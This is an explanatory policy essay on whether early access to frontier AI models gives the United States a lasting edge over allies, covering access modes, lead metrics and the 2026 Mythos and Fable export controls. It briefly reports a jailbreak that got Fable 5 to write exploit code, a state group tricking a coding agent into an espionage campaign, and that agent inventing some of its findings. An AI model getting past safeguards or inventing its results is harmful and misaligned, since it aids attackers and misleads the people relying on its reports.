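# Does access to the newest AI models give a lasting advantage over allies?

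## What it means to be ahead in AI access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Such models write software, analyse documents, find security flaws and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Only a small number of firms, all in the United States or China, can build them (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). Everyone else, including close US allies, uses frontier models on terms that the developers and their home governments set. Those terms can change suddenly. In June 2026, a US export directive led the developer Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers, including allied governments and businesses.

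Someone is ahead in AI access if they can use a stronger model than someone else can, or can use it sooner. How secure the leader's and follower's positions are depends a good deal on how the model reaches its users.

### How users reach a model

A trained model is physically a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes weights as the parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it, and everyone else has to go through someone who can.

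Most people use AI models through the developer's servers. The user types into an app, or a company's software sends text over the internet, and a data centre under the developer's control runs the model and returns the answer. The model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Since every request passes through these machines, the developer can log it, filter it or stop answering, and a government with authority over the developer can order it to stop. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that such an order can come without notice and usually leaves the customer without a contractual remedy.

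A restricted programme works the same way, except that applicants must first be approved. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations that want Mythos must apply through a verification programme. OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra. The general version declines to write proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations that an attacker could use a given flaw), and the company planned to loosen this restriction for defenders through a programme named Daybreak. The practice is older than the current dispute. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces it to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners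 first.

Governments also use models on classified networks, which hold secret material and are kept apart from the public internet. The developer or a cloud contractor installs the model on machines inside the network, so officials can enter secrets without sending them outside it. Access then depends on contracts and security clearances, and each newer version must be installed and approved before anyone on the network can use it.

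Finally, a developer can publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model and, with the right hardware, run it. People often call these open-weight models "open source", but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves that term for fuller releases, because developers who publish weights usually keep the training data and the training process to themselves. The framework also stresses that a developer who starts with a closed model can still open it later, but that publishing the weights is irreversible. Copies sit on other people's disks, in other jurisdictions, and work without any contact with the developer. Users can also alter their copies, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that they can remove content filters with very little effort.

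The programmer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded on 23 October that Moonshot's next model was available only over the network and that the company had promised to release the model's weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November. For those two weeks, a foreign company using Kimi K3.1 Pro could be cut off in much the same way as a customer of Anthropic. Afterwards it could keep a copy, but it still had no claim on the next version, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict future generations of its firms' models.

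### Gaps in capability, in time and in permission

Being "ahead" in AI can refer to what a country's models can do, how early it has them, or who may use them. These gaps often change independently, so arguments about allies go wrong when they use evidence of one gap as evidence of another.

The gap in capability is the difference between what two models can do. Testers express it in scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and its size depends heavily on the tasks chosen. On 23 October Willison reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 on its composite index, 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index with harder and more private tests, on which Claude still scored 58 but Kimi scored 46. The models were the same, so the 9 extra points came from the choice of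 tests. Even on the new index, Kimi came first in one of the nine evaluations, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a command-line terminal.

The benefit of access also depends on budget. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 only at its highest effort setting, which cost about ten times as much per task as the lowest, where it scored 35. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36 at full effort. An office that is allowed to use the strongest model but has a tight budget may therefore get no more out of it than another office gets from a much weaker one. The newest model is also not always much better than the one before. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.3 on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Opus 4.6, released ten weeks earlier, scored 155.6, and the margins of error overlap almost entirely.

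The gap in time needs three separate measures:

- Access delay is the time between the first user's access to a model and an excluded party's access to the same model.
- Catch-up lag is the time until a different developer offers a model as capable as the leader's.
- Absorption time is the time an institution needs to turn access to a model into working use.

If an American bank starts using a model in January and a French bank gets the same model in March, the access delay is two months. If a Chinese developer offers an equally capable model in June, its catch-up lag is five months. If the French bank needs until September to rebuild its fraud checks around the model, its absorption time is six months. A party excluded from the original model has to wait until it can get either that model or an equally good rival, whichever comes first. How it then puts the model to use is a matter of absorption,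 which export rules do not control.

Most published figures estimate how long open-weight models take to catch up with the leading models. The Singapore Consensus puts this lag at "only several months", and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it at a few months. RUSI is more doubtful and describes the data behind the usual figure as widely cited but "proof-challenged". This doubt seems fair, because measuring the lag requires deciding when two models are equal. In October, one version of a firm's index showed a Chinese model nearly level with the leader, while another version showed the same model well behind.

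The gap in permission is the difference in what two parties may do with an existing model. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 first on the most heavily weighted test in its index but noted that the model was "not currently available for use". The model's capability had not changed since the week before. The difference between Fable and Mythos is also one of permission, since a user without clearance for Mythos uses the same weights under tighter limits.

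There are also different kinds of permission to use a model. RUSI separates access for governments, for independent evaluators who test a model's safety, and for cybersecurity defenders who look for flaws in their own systems. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand access to a model to evaluate it, but this does not let European ministries use the model in their work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, advertises "priority access to top models". It may therefore see a model before most American companies do, but that does not by itself let a British bank use the model.

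### Four pairs of leader and follower

Each AI developer has access to its models before its own government does, because its staff work with them during training and testing, before anyone outside the company has seen them. An executive order of June 2026 shortened this lead by providing for a voluntary preview, in which the US government gets access to certain models before any other outside partner. RUSI objects that a classified threshold determines which models qualify, so outsiders cannot check the criteria. Even when the US government is ahead of its allies, it is still some way behind a handful of companies in California.

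The United States leads its allies mainly in permission and access delay. Allied countries build some models of their own, but their banks, ministries and hospitals can ordinarily buy American ones, so the weakness of domestic developers matters little unless that access is cut off. The harm from losing access would depend on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and open or cheap alternatives.

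For China, the important measures are capability and catch-up lag, because China has its own developers and its plans don't depend on American permission. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on Stanford University's AI Index, judge that the performance gap narrowed significantly over the past year. The October results from Artificial Analysis suggest the opposite for open-weight models, which is how the leading Chinese developers publish much of their work.

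Companies also lead one another, and these leads change fastest. Claude Opus 5.5 was first on the Artificial Analysis index on 27 October and fourth on 17 November, but Anthropic was first on both dates because it had released a stronger model by the second date. The companies trading places at the top were all American, so the United States' position relative to other countries did not change. A country can keep a lead over its allies even while its own companies overtake each other every month. The Google memo leaked in 2023, which writers quote for its claim that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", was about whether a company can hold off competitors, not whether a country can keep its lead.

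### Who builds the strongest models in December 2026

American companies make the top models on every general ranking cited here. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The order at the top depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, though they found it poor at software engineering.

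Epoch AI's own index also ranks Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra highest. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A government can use such rankings to see which model is stronger, but they are a weaker guide to how much of its work a model can take over.

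Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest among open-weight models in the October index. The best models whose weights were already public at that date were also Chinese and scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

"Intelligence" has two meanings in this subject, which can cause confusion. AI companies use it to mean problem-solving capacity, which they sell by the token (a fragment of a word). Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Governments also use the word for the work of secret services, finding out what others want to hide. Both meanings matter to a lead over allies, but a claim about one may not be true of the other.

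An adversary can buy a commercial American AI product and use it to gather secret intelligence. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into running an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. But the agent overstated its findings and invented some, so the operators had to check them by hand. A secret service with a better model still needs people who can tell real findings from false ones, as well as the intercepts and informants it needed before.

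### Why a lead over allies is different

The United States gives up little when it refuses a model to an adversary with which it already restricts trade in technology, but an ally that loses access can withhold something in return. Allies buy subscriptions that help pay for the next model, host data centres for American companies, and share intelligence, most closely in the Five Eyes arrangement with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They also supply chipmaking equipment and components that the United States cannot quickly replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that AI processors need.

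A lead over allies in AI access can also become a weak point for the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country whose enemies attack with frontier models that its own defenders cannot get is in the position of an under-resourced organisation with old systems. If that country holds American secrets, the United States is exposed too.

US policy has not treated allies consistently. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers and gave eighteen close allies preferential access to advanced chips. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect. The June 2026 directive covered all foreigners and at first made no exception for allies.

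The United States still has reasons to want a lead over its allies, since their companies compete with American ones and each additional user is another place from which a model's secrets might leak. But allies who doubt their access can respond by building their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to GPS, the American satellite navigation system, whose civilian signal the United States deliberately degraded until 2000 and could still deny in a crisis. Europe paid for a second system, Galileo, despite being a longtime American ally. Whether withholding a model is worth that reaction depends on how much a government or company gains, and for how long, when it has the newest model and its allies have only the previous one.

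## The argument for a lasting advantage and the argument against it

The claim that the newest model gives a lasting advantage rests on four premises:

1. The newest model does valuable things that the previous one cannot.
2. Its developer, or the developer's government, can keep others from using it.
3. Those who have the model can put it to use before the others do.
4. A newer model arrives before the others catch up.

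If any of the first three is false, the leader gains little from being first. The fourth determines how long the advantage lasts. Any one of the four can be false while the others are true. For example, even if Washington can cut off an ally, American agencies may not make good use of the model in the meantime.

### Who expects the lead to last

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" but does not explain why the advantage would endure. Allies are not the target, and the memorandum mentions them only in telling the State Department to share findings with them about threats from foreign AI. Much of the text is about using models quickly. It calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay" and orders agencies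 to close the gap between what those staff have and what the public can already use. It also demands that no company be able to switch off a system that American forces depend on, an assurance that allied customers of the same companies lack.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published the month before, does offer an explanation. It sketches two futures for the competition between the United States and China. In the one Anthropic prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. It argues that a country with more chips can run more experiments, which lead to better training methods, and that models that help with AI research then speed up the search for further improvements. Anthropic writes that an advantage in computing power "compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead". It expects a government that controls a model with a new military capability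 to field it in "weeks, not years".

In this argument, the leader is the United States together with its allies. Anthropic gives no reason to want a lead over Britain or Japan, though the same mechanism would disadvantage any country short of chips.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It asks for tighter controls on the chips that reach its Chinese competitors, for action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and for government promotion of American AI exports. The company thinks the 12-to-24-month lead is possible if policymakers act on this advice. In May it said the actual lead over China was "at least several months". In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His earlier statements were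 more tentative. In an essay quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he saw "at least the possibility" of turning a temporary lead into a durable one.

The fullest argument that access will be narrow comes from Leicht, in *Cut Off*, an essay on AI policy from the weeks after Anthropic first limited its Mythos model to selected partners. Leicht gives three reasons why access to the best models will become scarce:

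- **Security.** A developer whose model can find software flaws will give it to defenders before it gives it to the public. A developer that fears distillation will also vet its customers, because it cannot recover its research costs if a follower copies each model within six months.
- **Computing power.** A software company can sell one more licence at almost no cost, but every user of a frontier model takes up chips that could serve someone else. Efficiency gains do not solve this, Leicht argues, because they make last year's capabilities cheap while the newest ones grow more expensive.
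- **Government involvement.** Once American officials decide who gets a model, they can use that power for other purposes, such as breaking a deadlock in trade talks.

Leicht expects new models to be released in stages. National security agencies would get a new model first, then trusted defenders, then firms that pass strict checks, while everyone else would use it through limited products. Everyone would get unrestricted access only once the next generation had started going through the same stages. Leicht thinks this would be a bad outcome and proposes ways to avoid it.

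The June directive soon confirmed the warning about government. The prediction of general scarcity has been less accurate so far, since by the autumn Anthropic and OpenAI were selling their newest models to the public, with limits on some uses. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) treats lasting exclusion as one of four scenarios, called "Chokepoint World". This scenario requires both fast progress and a large frontier premium.

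### Who doubts it

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes what it calls the durable lead assumption, the belief that a temporary burst of speed can become a lasting gap that rivals cannot quickly close. Abiri, a law professor, is arguing against governments that drop safety rules to outrun China, but the argument for a lasting lead over allies would need the same assumption. Defenders of the assumption point to data centres too expensive for competitors to replicate, export controls that deny rivals the best chips, and the cost of switching for customers who have built one company's model into their systems.

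Abiri answers that AI knowledge spreads quickly and that costs fall. Developers publish many of their models, and researchers take their know-how with them when they change employers. The price of running a model fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Abiri also argues that chip controls pushed Chinese firms to get more out of weaker hardware. The article's main evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on that leaderboard shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.

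Those figures are now old, and the 12-point gap between Claude and Kimi on Artificial Analysis' harder October index suggests that the convergence has not simply continued. Leicht's point about efficiency also weakens the argument from falling prices, because a cheaper version of an old capability does not help someone who needs the newest one. Abiri accepts that giving up safety rules might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. The value of a short lead is therefore a separate question from its length.

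*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that winning a race to AGI may not give a country a decisive strategic advantage over a rival close behind. By AGI, the paper means AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. People who want their country to race for it expect the winner to gain enough of an advantage to take control over everyone else. They seem to assume that at some level of capability N, AI is decisive even against a rival at level N − 1, but according to the paper there may be no such level. AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country with level 15 and still not be decisive against one that is only slightly behind.

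They give several reasons why the advantage may not last. Military strength may depend mainly on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which a somewhat better model cannot quickly supply. Returns to extra computing power may diminish, making it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. A trailing country can also steal the leader's model weights or sabotage its data centres. They say none of these reasons is conclusive, and they acknowledge that AI that improves its own training methods could quickly open a large gap.

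The argument about levels concerns domination of other states, which is a very demanding standard. An American bank can take a French bank's customers without dominating it, and a model one level better may be enough for that. So the argument is a good reason to doubt the word "decisive" in NSPM-11, but it is much less relevant to ordinary commercial advantage.

### Whether the newest model adds anything that matters

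A new model can score almost the same as the old one, as Claude Opus 4.7 did compared with 4.6. Exclusive access is then worth little. When the new model is clearly better, its value still depends on the task.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work this out mathematically for two developers, one of which keeps raising its spending while the other does not. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so after t years the follower's effective computing power has grown by a factor of aᵗ. The leader also spends more each year, so its power has grown by bᵗ, where b is larger than a. What happens to the gap in performance depends on how performance rises with computing power:

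- If the measure has a ceiling, like a test scored out of 100, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing because both developers approach the same ceiling.
- If performance rises with the logarithm of computing power, the gap is t × log(b/a), which grows without limit.
- If performance rises with the logarithm of that logarithm, the gap settles at a constant. Measures without a ceiling have to grow more slowly than this for the follower to catch up.

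Fogelson and colleagues call measures on which the gap closes "meek" and the rest "mighty". The same ability can often be measured both ways. Suppose one model makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps and another in 0.1 percent. On a test of single steps, they score 99 and 99.9 percent, which looks nearly the same. On a task of 100 steps that a single mistake would ruin, the first model succeeds 37 percent of the time and the second 90 percent. The difference matters mainly to an office that wants to hand over the whole task instead of checking every step.

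This weakens some of Abiri's evidence. Abiri reports that the American lead on MMLU, a test scored out of 100, fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. Scores on such a test converge near the top even if the leader's models are pulling ahead in how long a task they can finish.

The mathematics applies only to the long run. Even on measures where the gap eventually closes, it widens first, possibly for a long time. The result also depends on both developers benefiting from general technical progress, so leaders could slow followers considerably by keeping their methods secret.

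How much allies need the newest models depends on which of their tasks have a ceiling, beyond which a better model adds little. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to secure "assured access to sufficient capability" and a fallback, and to leave the frontier to others. This advice is sound for tasks that a sufficient model can do well, such as translating documents or sorting applications. It is riskier where the reward goes to whoever performs best. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess engine adds nothing against human opponents, but it still beats weaker engines. Relative strength also matters when companies bid for a contract, or when an attacker and a defender race to find the same software flaw. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the leader can keep winning such contests even while the underlying gap in capability closes.

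### Whether the leader can keep others out

The June directive showed that the US government can interrupt access. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says the shutdown lasted 18 days. Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone, so American customers had no lead over foreign ones during that time. Excluding users gives the leading country an advantage only if the developer can tell which users are permitted and keep serving them.

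Even a developer that turns away every foreign customer may lose its exclusivity through copying or theft. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China or another state can copy or steal most of it overnight. This risk matters more for a lead over adversaries than for one over allies, since an ally has more to lose if caught stealing. But an ally could still benefit from a copy that someone else published.

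### Whether the holder acts first

This premise is the most likely to fail on its own, because exclusive access does not speed up an agency's purchasing, training or security checks. NSPM-11 implies that American national security staff have worse models than the public. Politics can also slow the leading country down. Breaking Defense reported that the memorandum courts AI companies in general but works against Anthropic, although the National Security Agency (NSA) uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the memorandum allows a waiver for it.

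A user may also have good reason to turn down the newest model. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) is a theoretical study of a firm choosing between an old AI system and a more capable one. If the firm's controls are weak, the more capable system exposes it to more damage, so the firm can profitably use that system for less of its work. The firm may then be better off with the old system, which the paper calls the "sandboxing trap". If so, the leader might first have to improve its controls, and an ally that already has good controls could overtake it despite getting access later.

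Anthropic's scenarios paper puts model capability first among the fronts of competition with China, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by building them into its economy and security services faster. If China could do that with weaker models, it is even more plausible that an ally could make up for getting the same model a few months late.

### Whether the next model arrives in time

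No model stays unmatched for long. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, by Amodei's figures. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* describes how developers with less computing power follow the leaders. Researchers talk to one another and change jobs, and competitors reconstruct methods from public information. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because other developers then know the effort is worthwhile. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

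Secrecy can delay a rival's response. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that keep their strongest systems internal for some time before releasing them. The longer that period, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds. Measuring a developer's lead from the day of public release therefore misses part of it.

The best case for an enduring advantage is that the leader could keep renewing its lead. A single model would give a lasting advantage only if others could not match it for years. A leader can renew its lead even if others match every model within months, as long as it has a better one by then. The queue that Leicht describes would produce this kind of lead, since everyone eventually gets each model but nobody outside the favoured group ever has the newest.

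A lead can stay the same length in months while the capability gap grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes this gap from the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader had the follower's current capability. In its model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. The paper concludes that diffusion determines how long catching up takes and that speed maintains the lead.

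In a simplified example with invented numbers, the leader gains 10 points of capability a month. The follower gains 4 from its own research, and diffusion closes a fifth of the gap each month. The gap settles at 30 points, where diffusion adds 6 points a month and the follower gains 10 in total, the same as the leader. The follower is then three months behind. If research doubles in speed on both sides, the gap settles at 60 points, but the follower is still three months behind. Similarly, an ally that receives every model three months late falls further behind in what its models can do when progress speeds up, even though the delay stays the same.

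A lead that depends on new models lasts only while developers keep producing them. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). He called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic could lose its place among American companies because of the delay, but the United States would lose its lead over allies only if the other American developers stopped as well.

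### Counting the lead in months

Access delay, catch-up lag and absorption time combine into a simple estimate of who uses a new capability first:

**Effective lead = min(access delay, catch-up lag) + ally's absorption time − leader's absorption time**

"Min" means the smaller of the two figures, which is used because the ally can start with whichever model arrives first. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

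Suppose the leader gets a model at the start of the year, its ally gets the same model 3 months later, and a rival developer would need 7 months to match it. The ally takes 4 months to put the model to work, while the leader takes 8 because its bureaucracy is larger and slower. The ally is therefore using the model after 7 months, one month before the leader, so the leader's effective lead is 3 + 4 − 8 = −1 month.

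If the leader refuses access outright, the ally waits 7 months for the rival's model and is ready after 11. The leader is still ready after 8, so its lead is 3 months. Refusal has added 4 months to the lead, and refusing for longer would add nothing, because the ally can use the rival's model from the seventh month. The leader could have gained the same 3-month lead by cutting its own absorption time from 8 months to 4 and leaving the ally's access as it was.

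The catch-up lag in this calculation has to be that of a developer whose model the ally can use. If Washington restricts a single company, another American company may offer an equally capable model within a few months. If it restricts all American companies, the ally may have to wait for a Chinese model, which could take 6 to 12 months by Amodei's figures, and the ally may not want to use that model for sensitive work.

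The sum also leaves out how much each month matters, which depends on whether the new model makes a difference to the task, and how much computing power each side has. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, so with equally good models it could run about nine times as many AI workers. More computing power also speeds up research, though less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a related point, that export controls affect a country's whole AI ecosystem more than any single training run. A country can therefore match the best model and still be unable to run it on the same scale. The ratio between the United States and a given ally will differ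 from the one with China, but an ally with same-day access and few chips would have the same problem, even though the formula would show no delay.

The formula also leaves out gains that outlast the lead. A government that uses 3 months of exclusive access to find and repair flaws in its power grid keeps the repairs, and a secret service keeps the documents it stole. A company may keep the customers it won in that time, since they would have to rebuild their systems to leave. But a ministry that spent those months summarising its files faster will keep little advantage once the ally has the model too.

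## How the newest models were kept from allies in 2026

Both American developers and the American government kept models from allies in 2026. The developers chose who could use their products. The government usually made requests and issued a legal order only once.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead of releasing it to the public, Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). All eleven partners are based in the United States.

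Members received the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code and open-source software for flaws or staging mock attacks on their own systems. Anthropic covered up to $100 million of this use. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times what the company now charges for Fable 5.2. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was longer than it appears from the public dates.

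In late April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The White House told Anthropic it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about security. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reported that they also doubted Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the additional companies without hindering the government's own use. Leicht described this scarcity, in which the government competes with foreign customers for the same chips.

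European officials were meanwhile asking for access to the model. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that by mid-May the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times and still had no access, while the largest American banks already had it. The EU was not shut out of every American model of this kind, because OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the Commission's AI Office and with European businesses and governments.

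On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members of the programme in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Each had to meet security requirements before starting, so these organisations got the model at least eight weeks after the first partners. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Eight weeks is a small part of that period, but defenders may badly need that time if attackers get a similar model sooner.

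### The executive order of 2 June

On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their skill in cyberattacks. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and the government helps choose those partners.

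The government's 30-day preview comes before release to partners, so an ally's company that is not on the partner list would wait through the preview and then for however long the partners have the model to themselves. The order does not tell developers to exclude allies, and it states that nothing in the section creates a mandatory licence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the preview period had reportedly been 90 days before companies lobbied against it.

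### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a few Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department placed both under export controls, which the United States normally applies to weapons and sensitive technology.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to export the models, re-export them or transfer them within the country, and threatened penalties for breaches, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The controls covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

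Anthropic received the US government's letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that, according to a source familiar with the company, Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

Anthropic could not comply with the order by blocking only foreigners, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A billing address may show a customer's location, but not the user's citizenship. Many requests also come from software rather than directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies build models into sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, any of which might pass on a foreign employee's work. An American firm with one Canadian engineer could therefore break the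 rule without anyone opening Anthropic's app.

So Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, and customers in France, Japan and the United States fell back on Claude Opus 4.8. But the Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cited officials and company executives who said the Pentagon and other US agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models. If they were right, the directive gave those agencies a lead over allied governments.

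Limiting access to an approved list also caused problems. In April, Anthropic investigated reports that a small group in a private online forum had accessed Mythos without permission. In June, problems arose over who belonged on the list. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* relays a Washington Post report that Anthropic had submitted 111 organisations for government approval, then added 50 more without promptly telling officials. While checking the additions, the White House reportedly found a South Korean telecoms operator that it suspected of links with China.

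According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, Wired later identified the operator as SK Telecom and reported that the White House had ordered Anthropic to revoke the company's access days before the directive. South Korea's three large operators had denied involvement. An ally's biggest mobile network thus apparently lost access to the model because of an allegation which its own government had no part in judging.

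### The reasons officials gave, and the doubts about them

The immediate reason was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. This mattered because anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would in effect have Mythos.

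Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing special. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. It reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is correct, withdrawing Fable did not keep this skill from anyone, because a Chinese company already offered a model that had it.

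Officials also told reporters that Anthropic had behaved badly. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported the same complaint in stronger terms. But according to the Washington Post, officials had been considering export controls for several weeks. If so, Amazon's report may have hastened a decision that was already likely.

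Another reported concern was that a group linked to China had used the jailbreak. Nolan writes that Semafor, which reported the suspicion, could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

One official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could respond to the jailbreak with a better filter, but it could not meet this condition by changing the model. American agencies were to repair their systems first, and an allied agency with the same flaws would have had to leave them open for longer.

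The policy analyst Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the move was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused contract terms allowing "all lawful purposes", and the two were already in court over the label. Sacks denied that the move was connected to that dispute.

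OpenAI's treatment gave critics a better argument. On 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws. Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that OpenAI faced no such controls and expanded its partnerships with organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the EU. An administration official had said that other models on the market were less capable than Mythos. That claim is hard to accept given the CyberGym scores, although reproducing a known flaw is a narrower skill than finding a new one and building an attack on it.

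### Refusal at the G7

Britain asked for an exemption for its nationals and companies. A Trump official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 member, would be "completely illogical", in a report that Awesome Capital reposted as *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* quoted a source who gave Britain "zero chance" of special treatment, and said officials thought they were more likely to eventually lift the controls worldwide.

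The refusal made some sense for Fable, a public model, because a flaw in its filters is just as dangerous when the user is in London. It made less sense for Mythos 5, which went only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted. The government could have checked British power companies individually, as it later did with American ones.

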